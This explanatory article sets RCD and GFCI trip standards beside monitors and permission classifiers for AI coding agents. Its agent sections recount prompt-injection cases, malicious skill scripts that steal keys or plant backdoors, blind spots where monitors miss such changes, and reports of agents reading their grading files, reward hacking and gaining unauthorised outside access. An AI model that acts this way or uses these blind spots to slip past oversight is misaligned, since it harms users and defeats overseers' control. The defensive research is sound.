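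Three signals then link events to the model's replies: process descent, timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply), and what the researchers call argument matching, where a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the operating system's record. A second language model judges whether the linked events look suspicious.

AgentSight slows an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, the tasks took an average of 2.9 per cent longer: 4.9 per cent for writing code, 3.4 per cent for studying a code repository and 0.4 per cent for compiling a program.

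In one of three case studies, an agent that had been told to build a program came across hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. The agent's own model had requested the command that sent the file, so a monitor looking for actions without a tool call would have found nothing. AgentSight's links between events and requests supplied the evidence, but detection depended on the second model's judgement of whether the actions fit the task. The other two studies involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a team of six agents that delayed one another by competing for the same files. All three are demonstrations, and the researchers did not measure how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong request or fails to link it.

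Descent and timing both fail to link an effect to the agent when the effect comes later. Suppose an agent writes a script and asks the computer's scheduler to run it every hour. The agent may have finished its job by the time the script first runs. The script is not a descendant of the agent because the scheduler started it, and an hour is far outside a half-second window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by labelling whatever the agent touches. Each request to the model receives a number, which labels the process that made the request and any program that process starts. When a labelled process writes a file, the file takes the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections can also pass the label on. In the scheduler example, the script still carries the label an hour later and passes it to the process that runs it, so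 a connection made by that process can be traced to the original request.

The researchers tested AgentLoupe on two cases. In one, a scheduled script opened a network connection. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a settings file, and a separate session later read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe traced both effects to their origin. It slowed three coding tasks by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 per cent for AgentSight on the same machine.

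Labels can also spread too far. A file the agent touched affects a program, the program writes more files, and soon much of the computer carries the label, a problem known as dependency explosion. AgentLoupe limits it by starting a new label with each independent request from the user, while keeping a pointer to the old one. Bao and colleagues say that the risk remains and that they have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or get lost.

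*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks processes and files in a similar way but deliberately accepts some extra marks. When a marked program ends, its mark also passes to the program that started it, even if no data did. This avoids losing track of programs that exist for only a moment. The extra marks lead to unwanted trips if a monitor uses marks to decide which events belong in E, and to misses if it counts marks as explanations.

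Even a complete chain of causes behind an operation does not show that the operation was permitted. *Agent libOS* (2026) records which model call led to which operation but, by design, never treats that chain as an authorisation.

### Fixed rules on single events

AgentSpy checks for forbidden events without identifying which request caused them. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine (a simulated computer) and records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. It raises an alert when a system call breaks a rule against one of four kinds of behavior: reading passwords or other secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts not on the allowlist.

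Bühler and colleagues illustrate the method with a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that helps an agent with a particular kind of job. The skill is for checking citations, but someone has added a harmful script to it. The trajectory contains one command, which ran the script and finished successfully. The system-level record shows that the script opened the user's private key, a file that gives access to other computers, and then contacted an unlisted host. Each of these system calls triggers an alert. Under the definition above, the tool call caused both events, but no permission covered them.

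The researchers then tested five categories of attack that used such scripts. They ran one task for each category five times with the instruction to run the script and five times without it, 50 runs in all. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. Those 14 included every case of data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware installation. AgentSpy raised no false alarms, though only 32 runs were free of harmful behaviour.

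All four misses were in the fifth category, backdoors. The script added an attacker's server to the project's version-control settings as a place to send copies of the code. This change was inside the folder the agent was allowed to edit and involved no network traffic. AgentSpy would raise an alert if the agent later sent code to that server. Catching the change itself would require a rule written for the task, because some tasks normally involve adding a server.

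None of AgentSpy's rules is a balance, but some resemble an RCD more than others. The rule on hosts refuses every destination that is not on its list, so nobody had to guess where an attacker would send data. The rule on secrets protects only the locations that someone thought to include. It is closer to the old voltage-operated breaker, which could detect only current that flowed through its own coil.

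System-level records can also reveal behaviour that breaks no rule. In the study of 77 tasks, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read summaries of the records and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them. The most common kind was network access that nobody had requested. In six combinations, the agent had read the files used to grade it. To find these cases, a person had to compare the events with the purpose of the task.

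### What a permission covers

Argus, a system for Linux, goes furthest in trying to work out permissions automatically (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*). A language model lists the files and hosts named in the user's request and what the user wants done with each. The software then deletes any item that the request's wording does not support. For example, a request to fix a failing test in a folder lets the agent read and change files there. An administrator adds resources that users rarely mention, such as the package library.

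Argus compares the agent's operations with these rights. If an operation has no match and could leak data or change something outside the project, a second language model reviews it and approves it only if its confidence is at least 70 per cent. Many harmless operations skip this review. For example, running tests may involve hundreds of files that the user did not name, and Argus lets programs read them unless they are on a list of sensitive files.

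Only the user's words can create rights. The agent's model often repeats names it has read in web pages or documents, so if its messages could also create rights, a malicious page could authorise its own instructions. This rule corrects a weakness in any definition of unexplained effects that relies on tool calls alone, since a tool call shows only that the model asked for something. Evidence that the call was permitted has to come from a source the model cannot influence.

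Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attacks on each of four models. On average, 74.1 per cent of the attacks failed, but that includes attacks the agent itself ignored. Argus reduced the share of successful attacks by 28.6 percentage points compared with no defence. It did best against attacks that needed an unusual operation, such as starting an unexpected program or contacting an unknown host. In three groups of such attacks, at least 73.3 per cent failed on every model.

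The results were much worse when the attack used the same operations as the job, such as reading files, searching and fetching web pages. On three of the four models, only 20 to 46.7 per cent of those attacks failed. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.7, refused nearly all of them without help. The second language model had to decide most of these cases, because the operations were hard to distinguish from ordinary work. If the agent writes something false into a file that the user asked it to edit, Argus offers no guarantee, since every operation was authorised.

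Argus also shows that permissions, unlike currents, cannot be added together without regard to what happened before. An agent may connect to the package library as part of its normal work. Once one of its processes has read a secret file, Argus no longer automatically accepts the same connection from that process, and refers it to the second model. Reading the file and making the connection may each be permitted, but together they could be a theft.

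The same event can even be permitted in one case and forbidden in another without any physical difference. Bao and colleagues note that whether writing to the scheduler's file is harmless or malicious depends on the request that led to it. If a user says halfway through a job that the agent may now contact a third host, a forbidden connection becomes a permitted one, although the packets are identical. Meaning is just as hard to measure, because a secret can leave the computer as a translation or summary that shares no run of bytes with the original.

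Charge is conserved regardless of anyone's intent, and so is the number of packets at a closed boundary, once the monitor allows for losses. A mismatch in the packet count is therefore a measurement. Permission and meaning follow no such law, so when a monitor checks a list of events, which ones are left unexplained depends on how accurately somebody has described what the agent may do.

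## Trip current, trip time and unwanted trips

An RCD that tripped at the slightest imbalance would protect people best, but it would also cut the power whenever an appliance with no fault leaked a little current to earth. Engineers base the trip level on how much current a body can survive and for how long, and ordinary leakage has to stay below that level.

### How much current a person can survive

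Starting in the 1940s, Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the current at which people can no longer let go of a wire. Volunteers gripped the wire while he slowly raised the current. The limit averaged about 16 mA for 134 men and 10.5 mA for 28 women. Dalziel calculated that 99.5 per cent of men could still let go at 9 mA and 99.5 per cent of women at 6 mA.

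Fibrillation was too dangerous to study in volunteers. Dalziel relied on experiments in which researchers had given shocks to dogs, sheep, calves and pigs, and assumed that the dangerous current increases with body weight. For people weighing 50 kilograms, Dalziel estimated the largest current that would leave 99.5 per cent of them free of fibrillation:

I = 116 / √t

I is the current in milliamperes and t is the duration in seconds. Doubling the current cuts the safe time to a quarter. By this formula, a person could withstand the 230 mA from the earlier examples for 0.25 seconds. CDC's comparison of 100 mA for three seconds with 900 mA for 0.03 seconds follows nearly the same rule, since the current squared times the duration is 30,000 for the first and 24,300 for the second.

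In 1980, Gottfried Biegelmeier and W. R. Lee questioned the square-root rule, arguing that the danger rises steeply once a shock lasts longer than a heartbeat. A very short shock can cause fibrillation only if it arrives in the brief phase when the heart muscle is recovering from a beat. A longer one is sure to cover that phase and can also trigger extra beats that leave the heart more vulnerable.

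The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards used in most countries, drew a chart that reflects this later view. The chart, in a document called IEC 60479, plots the current through the body against the duration of the shock and divides the area into four zones. ABB's *Protection against earth faults with Residual Current Devices* (2015) describes them for alternating current of 15 to 100 cycles a second:

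| Zone | Usual effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | No reaction |
| 2 | No harmful effects |
| 3 | Muscle cramps, difficulty in breathing and reversible disturbances of the heartbeat, usually without lasting damage |
| 4 | Possible ventricular fibrillation, cardiac arrest, stopped breathing and severe burns |

A curve called c1 marks the lower edge of zone 4. ABB overstates the risk near this curve when it warns that a current beyond it is likely to kill unless it is interrupted quickly. ABB's own figure for 100 mA lasting half a second, which is close to c1, is a 0.14 per cent probability of fibrillation. Dalziel's formula gives a limit of 164 mA for the same duration, at a risk of 0.5 per cent.

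The first device sensitive enough to use this knowledge came from the South African gold mines, where electrocution was a serious hazard. In 1955 Henri Rubin, an engineer at a Johannesburg manufacturer, built a system that tripped at 250 mA, when comparable equipment needed about 10 A. By early 1956 he had a prototype adjustable to trip between 12.5 and 17.5 mA. It used a magnetic amplifier, a powered coil and core that strengthen a weak signal, because Rubin considered the transistors of the time too unreliable. The prototype's trip current and speed were well within the limits that Dalziel had found for fibrillation. After a woman died from a shock at home in the mining village of Stilfontein, the company installed a few hundred 20 mA units in houses there in 1957 and 1958. Dalziel developed a transistor version in 1961, which became the American GFCI.

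### The limits in the standards

The common European rating of 30 mA is meant to prevent fibrillation. Any current too small to trip the device must be harmless to the heart however long it lasts. BEAMA puts the start of the danger at 40 mA, which leaves a margin of 10 mA. When a current is large enough to trip the device, the device must cut it off before the shock lasts long enough to reach zone 4.

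IEC 61008-1 (IEC, 2012), the product standard for household RCDs without overcurrent protection, sets the time limits. Wylex's data sheet, *Lifeline Range RCDs*, gives the same figures as ABB. An ordinary device must open within 300 milliseconds at its rated residual current, 150 milliseconds at twice that current and 40 milliseconds at five times. For a 30 mA device, those currents are 30, 60 and 150 mA. It must also stay closed at 15 mA, half its rating. Between 15 and 30 mA it may trip or stay closed, so the trip currents of two devices with the same label can differ by a factor of almost two.

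These limits apply to smooth alternating current at mains frequency. The standards allow wider ranges for other waveforms. According to ABB, a Type B device may need up to 14 times its rated current to trip at 1,000 cycles a second, or 420 mA for a 30 mA device.

The American level follows from Dalziel's work on letting go. Under UL 943, the American product standard, an ordinary GFCI must stay closed below 4 mA and must trip at 6 mA, the current at which almost all the women could still open their hands. UL 943 also sets the longest permitted time T, in seconds, for a current I in milliamperes:

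T = (20 / I)^1.43

At 6 mA, (20/6)^1.43 gives 5.6 seconds. At 264 mA, the same formula gives 0.025 seconds, the one fortieth of a second that OSHA quotes. A current of 264 mA would flow through a body resistance of only 500 ohms at 132 volts, 10 per cent above the normal American supply voltage. Dalziel's formula for fibrillation gives a limit of 0.19 seconds at that current, nearly eight times as long.

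The table applies both sets of limits to the same currents.

| Current to earth | 30 mA RCD must open within | American GFCI must open within |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mA | Must stay closed | 5.6 s |
| 15 mA | Must stay closed | 1.5 s |
| 30 mA | 0.3 s | 0.56 s |
| 60 mA | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| 150 mA | 0.04 s | 0.056 s |
| 264 mA | 0.04 s | 0.025 s |

The American device is more sensitive, but the international standard requires a faster response between 30 and 150 mA. The greatest difference is at the top of the table, where someone with 14 mA flowing through their arm may be unable to let go of the wire and a 30 mA RCD will not trip.

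### Why a sensitive device does not make the shock smaller

An RCD protects people by reducing how long they are exposed to a current, as Siemens' primer *Residual Current Protective Devices* explains. Its rating does not limit the size of that current, which depends on the supply voltage and the body's resistance. The RCD's closed contacts add almost no resistance, so the 230 mA in the earlier examples flows through the person whether the device is rated at 10, 30 or 300 mA.

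An RCD also cannot detect the danger until some current takes the wrong route. At 230 mA, a 30 mA device must open within 40 milliseconds, or two cycles of the European mains supply, assuming its switch works. The person feels a painful jolt and may fall if they are on a ladder, but 40 milliseconds is less than a sixth of the time that Dalziel's formula allows.

The rating matters for smaller currents, such as those that pass through dry skin or thick shoes. A 30 mA device might not trip if a person conducts 20 mA, but a 10 mA device would. Siemens places the trip curve of a 10 mA device in zone 2, where muscle cramps do not usually occur, and recommends such devices for sensitive areas such as bathrooms. However, a 10 mA device may also trip on as little as 5 mA of harmless leakage.

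### Leakage from healthy appliances

Many electronic appliances leak a small current to earth by design. Their power supplies switch current on and off at high speed, which would cause radio interference, so manufacturers fit filters with capacitors between the live wire and the earth wire. A capacitor is a pair of metal layers separated by insulation. It blocks steady current but lets a little alternating current through. Long cables also leak current this way, because their live and earth wires run side by side with insulation between them.

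Suppose five appliances on one 30 mA device each leak 3.5 mA, a common upper limit in standards for plug-in equipment. The sum is:

5 × 3.5 mA = 17.5 mA

No appliance is faulty, but the total is above the 15 mA at which the device must stay closed. A device that trips at 16 mA will not stay on with all five appliances connected, while one that trips at 25 mA will stay on until someone adds three more. An electrician who replaces the first device with the second might conclude that the first was defective, although both meet the standard.

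Siemens recommends keeping standing leakage below 30 per cent of the rating, or 9 mA for a 30 mA device. At most two of these appliances would fit within that limit. Two would be too many for an American GFCI, which must trip at 6 mA.

Standing leakage also changes how the device responds to a person. The current through a capacitor peaks a quarter of a cycle before the voltage, while the current through a body peaks at almost the same time as it, so the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. With 17.5 mA of leakage and 20 mA through a person, the residual current is √(17.5² + 20²), or 26.6 mA, and the leakage helps the device trip sooner. In a building with a three-phase supply, leakage from one live wire can instead partly cancel the current through a person who touches another.

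Motor drives can leak much more than household electronics. They have large filters, and the rapid switching of their output sends current through the capacitance of the motor cable. According to Siemens, shielded cables leak about 0.2 to 1 mA per metre. A 30-metre cable could therefore leak 6 to 30 mA, and the upper end of that range is enough on its own to trip a 30 mA device.

### Surges and other brief disturbances

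Some unwanted trips happen only when someone switches on a machine. The contacts of an ordinary switch do not all close at exactly the same time, so for a few thousandths of a second only some of a filter's supply wires may be connected. The currents that normally balance inside the filter then flow to earth. Siemens says such a pulse can reach several amperes and trip even a 300 mA device. An electrician who measures the leakage afterwards may find no sign of the pulse.

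Distant lightning has a similar effect. It sends a brief high-voltage surge along the supply cables, which drives current to earth through every filter and cable. Standards bodies imitate such surges with a pulse that peaks in about 8 microseconds and falls to half its peak by 20 microseconds. The IEC also specifies a test with a rapidly oscillating current, which must not trip any device covered by its product standard.

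A large load, such as a big motor starting or a bank of lamps switching on, can trip an RCD even when no current is leaking. The live and neutral wires are not perfectly symmetrical inside the ring, so a very large current can magnetise one part of it more than another. The coil then produces a signal even though the two currents are equal. Siemens says the standard requires devices to withstand this effect at up to six times their rated load current, which is 240 A for a device rated to carry 40 A.

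### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to reduce the leakage. Siemens suggests filters that leak less, shorter motor cables and switches that close all their contacts at once. Several machines can also share one filter, which usually leaks less than separate ones. But a weaker filter lets more radio interference through, and a building's owner usually cannot redesign the appliances in it.

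Dividing the appliances among more RCDs avoids that problem. If each of the five appliances had its own, every RCD would carry only 3.5 mA of leakage, and a trip would disconnect only one circuit. With a single RCD for the whole house, a damp garden light can switch off the freezer. The owner has to pay for the extra RCDs and find room for them, although Siemens says that units combining an RCD with an overcurrent breaker need only slightly more space than separate ones. Someone also has to test every RCD.

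Larger buildings often have a second RCD nearer the supply to protect the cables and back up the devices on individual circuits. A fault on one circuit sends the same residual current through both devices, so both may trip. Selectivity means that only the device nearer the fault trips.

Different ratings alone give only partial selectivity. Suppose a 100 mA device feeds a 30 mA device and neither has a time delay. By ABB's rule, the downstream device is certain to trip alone only when the current is between its own rating and half the upstream rating, here 30 to 50 mA. The 230 mA that flows through a person is far above that range, so both devices may trip and cut power to the whole building.

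A time delay in the upstream device solves this. Wylex and ABB give these limits for time-delayed devices, known as Type S:

| Residual current | Ordinary device opens within | Type S stays closed for at least | Type S opens within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × rating | 0.3 s | 0.13 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 × rating | 0.15 s | 0.06 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 × rating | 0.04 s | 0.05 s | 0.15 s |

A current of 230 mA is more than five times the 30 mA device's rating, so that device must open within 0.04 seconds. The same current is only 2.3 times the rating of a 100 mA Type S device upstream, which stays closed for at least 0.05 seconds, and by then the current has stopped. ABB also recommends that the upstream rating be three times the downstream one, because a delay alone does not guarantee that the downstream device opens first at small currents.

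The delay weakens protection on the wiring between the two devices. ABB says manufacturers cannot make Type S devices with ratings below 100 mA, so these devices give no extra protection to someone who touches a live wire upstream of the 30 mA device. ABB considers this acceptable because unskilled people are much less likely to touch live parts near the main panel than at the ends of the circuits.

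For surges, manufacturers sell devices with a much shorter delay of about 10 milliseconds, which Siemens calls Type K and ABB calls APR. They do not trip on a pulse that ends within the delay, but they still meet the 40-millisecond limit. They can therefore be rated at 30 mA and protect people, though the delay lets a shock last slightly longer. ABB's APR devices withstand surge peaks of 3,000 A, against 250 A for its ordinary ones. ABB says they eliminate 99.9 per cent of unwanted trips but gives no data. Short-delay devices would not help with the five appliances, because their leakage never stops.

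Equipment that leaks too much for a 30 mA device can have one rated at 100 or 300 mA. This still protects against fire. At 230 volts, a leak of 300 mA releases 69 watts, and Siemens says that about 70 watts is enough to start one. It can also protect people from a live metal casing, provided the earth connection is good. Where a building relies on its own rod in the soil, ABB gives the condition:

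IΔn ≤ 50 V / R

R is the resistance of the earth connection in ohms. The rule ensures that the device trips before the casing exceeds 50 volts. A 300 mA device needs a resistance of 167 ohms or less, while a 30 mA device works with up to 1,667 ohms. Neither a 100 mA nor a 300 mA device adequately protects someone who touches a live wire directly, so this remedy suits fixed machinery better than wall sockets.

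In a few places a loss of power is more dangerous than the fault. An RCD that switched off an operating theatre could kill the patient. According to ABB, hospitals and mines use supplies with no direct connection to earth in such cases. A first fault then causes only a tiny current, because the current has no easy path back to the supply, and the equipment keeps running. But staff must find and repair that fault before a second one occurs, since two faults together can complete a dangerous loop.

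Other installations use a residual-current monitor, which has the same kind of sensor as an RCD but raises an alarm instead of opening a switch. It can warn of slowly failing insulation before an RCD would trip. On its own, it does not protect a person who is already receiving a shock. Siemens notes that such monitors are not approved for automatic disconnection under the product standard.

### The American dispute over outdoor air conditioners

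A rule in the US National Electrical Code shows how hard it can be to choose between these risks. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the code as a model, and states and cities decide whether to adopt it. Section 210.8(F), new in the 2020 edition, required GFCI protection for outdoor outlets at homes if the outlets were on single-phase circuits of up to 50 amperes and 150 volts to ground. The rule covered most 240-volt air conditioners, because American homes get 240 volts from two live wires that are each at 120 volts to ground.

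The rule applied to "outlets", a word the code uses for any point where equipment takes current from the wiring, according to *Sept. 1 Deadline Looms for Code Changes on Outdoor Outlets, GFCIs* (2026), an article from the home builders' association NAHB. The rule therefore covered air conditioners and heat pumps with permanent connections as well as those with plugs.

Accounts in the electrical trade trace the rule to the death of a child who touched an outdoor air conditioner whose metal casing had become live. If the earth wire is broken or missing, this fault does not trip an ordinary breaker, but a GFCI trips when someone touches the metal.

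Problems appeared soon after states adopted the rule. Texas applied it from November 2020, and GHBA (2021), the Houston builders' association, described widespread reports of air conditioners that would not run on a GFCI. Minnesota began to enforce it in April 2021. Its inspectors and electricians recorded many trips that they found hard to fix, according to an account that NFPA (2026) reproduces in a later proposal. The only solution at the time was for inspectors to allow breakers without GFCI protection so that people could cool their homes.

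Laezman's *NFPA Could Allow More Time for Outdoor GFCIs* (2026) reports that the trips often came on very hot days. Losing an air conditioner in a heatwave can also be fatal for old or ill people. Contracting Business' *NFPA Seeks Comments on GFCI Rule for Outdoor HVAC Equipment* (2026) lists this danger among the unresolved concerns.

NFPA can change the code between editions through a tentative interim amendment. In September 2021 its Standards Council rejected two proposed amendments and issued a third, as EC&M's *NFPA Makes Ruling on Three TIAs Related to Sec. 210.8(F)* reports. According to the equipment maker Eaton, the third amendment exempted only units that use power electronics to control compressor speed, and only until January 1, 2023. These units have the same kind of motor drive that causes high-frequency leakage in other equipment.

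Air-conditioning contractors, home builders and manufacturers appealed for more. In August 2022 the Council exempted all listed heating and cooling equipment, meaning equipment certified by an approved laboratory. The contractors' association, ACCA, announced the result in *We Win!!* (2022). The amendment, NFPA's *TIA 70 23 3*, set the exemption to expire on September 1, 2026, to give both industries time to make their products compatible.

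As the date approached, the contractors asked for an extension to 2029. The Council refused in September 2025, as ACCA reported. The code panel had already rejected a similar request, saying it was keeping the date "to help drive urgency in resolving the problem of incompatibility". The air-conditioning manufacturers' association, AHRI, replied that urgency was not a technical reason.

AHRI then proposed September 1, 2028 as a compromise. The proposal, which NFPA published, relies mainly on laboratory tests with the Electric Power Research Institute. The engineers injected high-frequency currents into various GFCIs and found that some tripped at low levels while others tolerated much more, even though all met the product standard. That would explain why the same air conditioner may trip one breaker and run normally on another. At high frequencies, however, the injection circuit also let some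 ordinary 60-cycle current through, so the engineers could not always tell which current had caused a trip.

In the air conditioner the engineers examined, the contactor, an electrically operated switch that turns the unit on, interrupted only one of the two supply wires to the motor drive and its filter. With only the other wire connected, the filter drove current to earth, and large spikes appeared when the contactor closed. The engineers replaced one component at the unit's supply end, with the manufacturer's approval, and the equipment then worked as intended.

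This result supports both sides. AHRI argues that manufacturers who have not yet seen the findings need time to change their products. But a simple component change fixed that unit, which suggests that at least some of the trips come from the design of the air conditioner rather than an over-sensitive GFCI. The proposal does not estimate how many shocks the rule would prevent or how many people would suffer from lost cooling, so it does not establish which danger is greater.

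NEMA (2026), the association of electrical manufacturers, took the opposite side in Florida. In January it objected to a state amendment of the rule, arguing that the amendment would reduce a minimum life-safety requirement. Both associations have a commercial interest, since NEMA's members include GFCI makers and AHRI's members would have to redesign their equipment.

The 2026 edition of the code allows two types of device that can reduce unwanted trips. One is a GFCI marked HF or HF+, which tolerates more high-frequency leakage. The other, for heating and cooling equipment, is a Class C device, which may need up to 20 mA to trip instead of 6 mA and relies on a sound earth wire. Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 Adoption Review Change Summary* (2025) lists both options and states that the Class C option has no expiry date. The 2026 code also raises the rule's upper limit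 from 50 to 60 amperes, which brings more large air conditioners under it.

Class C reduces unwanted trips but gives less protection. Dalziel's average man could not have let go at 20 mA. A person with a body resistance of 1,000 ohms would still conduct 120 mA at 120 volts and trip the device, but someone with drier skin might conduct 15 mA without tripping it and be unable to let go of the casing.

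The exemption in the model code expired on September 1, 2026, eight days before the comment period on AHRI's proposed amendment closed. According to Contracting Business' *The HVAC GFCI Clock Is Ticking*, the amendment could pass only if a majority of the code committee supported it on technical merit and three quarters agreed that it was an emergency. The Standards Council then had to decide whether to issue it. A search in early December 2026 found no published decision.

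Installation requirements therefore vary by state. About 40 states had adopted the 2020 or 2023 edition by July 2026, according to HARDI's *What HVACR Distributors Need to Know About Outdoor HVAC GFCI Requirements* (2026), a guide from the distributors' association. AHRI counts 25 states that have removed the expiry date, exempted the equipment in some other way or deleted the section. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry accepts Class C devices for heating and cooling equipment after September 1, 2026, and does not require any GFCI when a homeowner replaces an existing unit on an unaltered circuit.

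## False alarms in monitors of AI agents

A monitor of an AI agent raises a false alarm when it flags an action the agent had permission to take. This is like an unwanted trip in an RCD. Engineers set an RCD's trip level using figures for how much current normally leaks and how much endangers the heart, but nobody has comparable figures for agents.

### Why agents have no 30 mA

The 30 mA rating is based on one physical quantity, the current through the body, and its effect on the heart. The heart reacts to 100 mA in the same way whichever appliance the current came from and whether or not anyone intended the shock. An AI agent's forbidden actions share no such quantity. An engineer could set a limit on bytes, files or hosts, but these counts don't measure harm. A 3,000-byte upload might contain a private key or a recipe, and deleting one file can do more damage than deleting a thousand.

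The nearest substitute is a graded judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a language model to score the harm in agent sessions from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant an action the user could fully reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale ranks harms but has no unit, so it cannot show whether two harms scored 7 are worse than one scored 10. Anthropic also needed a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since deleting a database may be disastrous unless it is the task the user assigned.

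### Fixed rules and scored judgements

A fixed rule, such as "block any contact with an unlisted host", needs no trip level, because a single contact triggers it. Its false alarms come from hosts that the work requires but the list omits, and they recur every time an agent tries to reach one.

The false-alarm rate of a fixed rule therefore depends on how well the list fits the job, and agents sometimes do a job in unexpected ways. Bühler and colleagues found unrequested network access in 8 of 88 combinations of task and model, including the citation check that turned to general search engines. A list based on the task's instructions would have blocked those searches. Blocking them would be a false alarm only if the user would not have minded the searches.

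With a scored judgement, a model assesses how likely an action is to be dangerous or unauthorised, and engineers decide how cautious it should be. More caution means more false alarms and fewer misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A second stage re-examines the flagged actions with step-by-step reasoning. It clears about 95 per cent of the false alarms, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4 per cent, but it also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate to 17 per cent.

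The classifier's errors also depend on the information it receives. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get actions approved. The engineers also tried removing the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### When violations are rare

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Let p be the share of actions that are violations, d the share of violations that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. The precision, meaning the share of alarms that are true, is:

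precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The top line counts true alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms.

Consider a company whose agents take a million actions a day, 10 of which are violations. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of violations and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions:

precision = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999) = 0.0089

The monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. At five minutes each, a reviewer needs about 84 hours to check them, and the monitor still misses one violation.

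Catching all ten violations would raise the monitor's precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1,000 in a million to about 9 in a million.

The precision also depends heavily on how common violations are. The table applies the same monitor to four different workloads.

| Violations per million actions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
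|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

A test set with many attacks makes a monitor's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models checked agents' logs. The models caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating), but the article reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that rate, 40 per cent of alarms are correct, and the share would be lower in logs where cheating was rarer.

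### Measured error rates

A small test cannot show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low. AgentSpy, for example, raised no false alarm in 50 runs. The highest rate that fits such a result at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which n runs in a row would pass without a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

f is about 6 per cent for the 50 runs, and about 9 per cent for the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. Those runs covered only five tasks, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of work. Showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes a false alarm would take about 3,000 harmless runs without an alarm.

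Permission classifiers in coding agents have been tested on a larger scale. Anthropic's auto mode uses one, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, a second agent approves or denies the request. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts about managing software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent could touch were not.

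| Classifier | Test cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | 160 actions in ambiguous tasks | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | |
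| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes | | 9.7% |

The 17 per cent is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might mistake a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

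Ji and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate 80 times Anthropic's. They attribute the difference between their miss rate and Anthropic's to the workload, and do not consider the two rates contradictory. An agent monitor has no single error rate, much as an RCD's trip current varies with the waveform.

OpenAI's figure of 0.9 per cent is only a rough guide to false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with those of users, so a denial counted as an error whenever a user had approved the same request. If users approved some dangerous requests without reading them, the reviewer was right to deny those. The figure also covers only requests to leave the sandbox. The denials make up 0.07 per cent of all the agent's actions.

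Miss rates in ordinary use are harder to measure, because someone has to find the violations that the monitor overlooked. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure miss rates for its internal monitoring.

Small false-alarm rates per action also add up over a long job. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, if the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10 per cent of one customer team's sessions contained a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. The figure does not separate correct denials from false alarms, so it cannot show this.

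### A search of 481 million transcripts

The largest published screening was retrospective. In a 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage escalated 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

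The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are often harmless, so the 9.2 million transcripts it escalated were not false alarms in the usual sense. A person could not have done the second stage, because one reader checking a transcript a minute without a break would need more than 17 years. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one run for every 1.3 million escalated transcripts.

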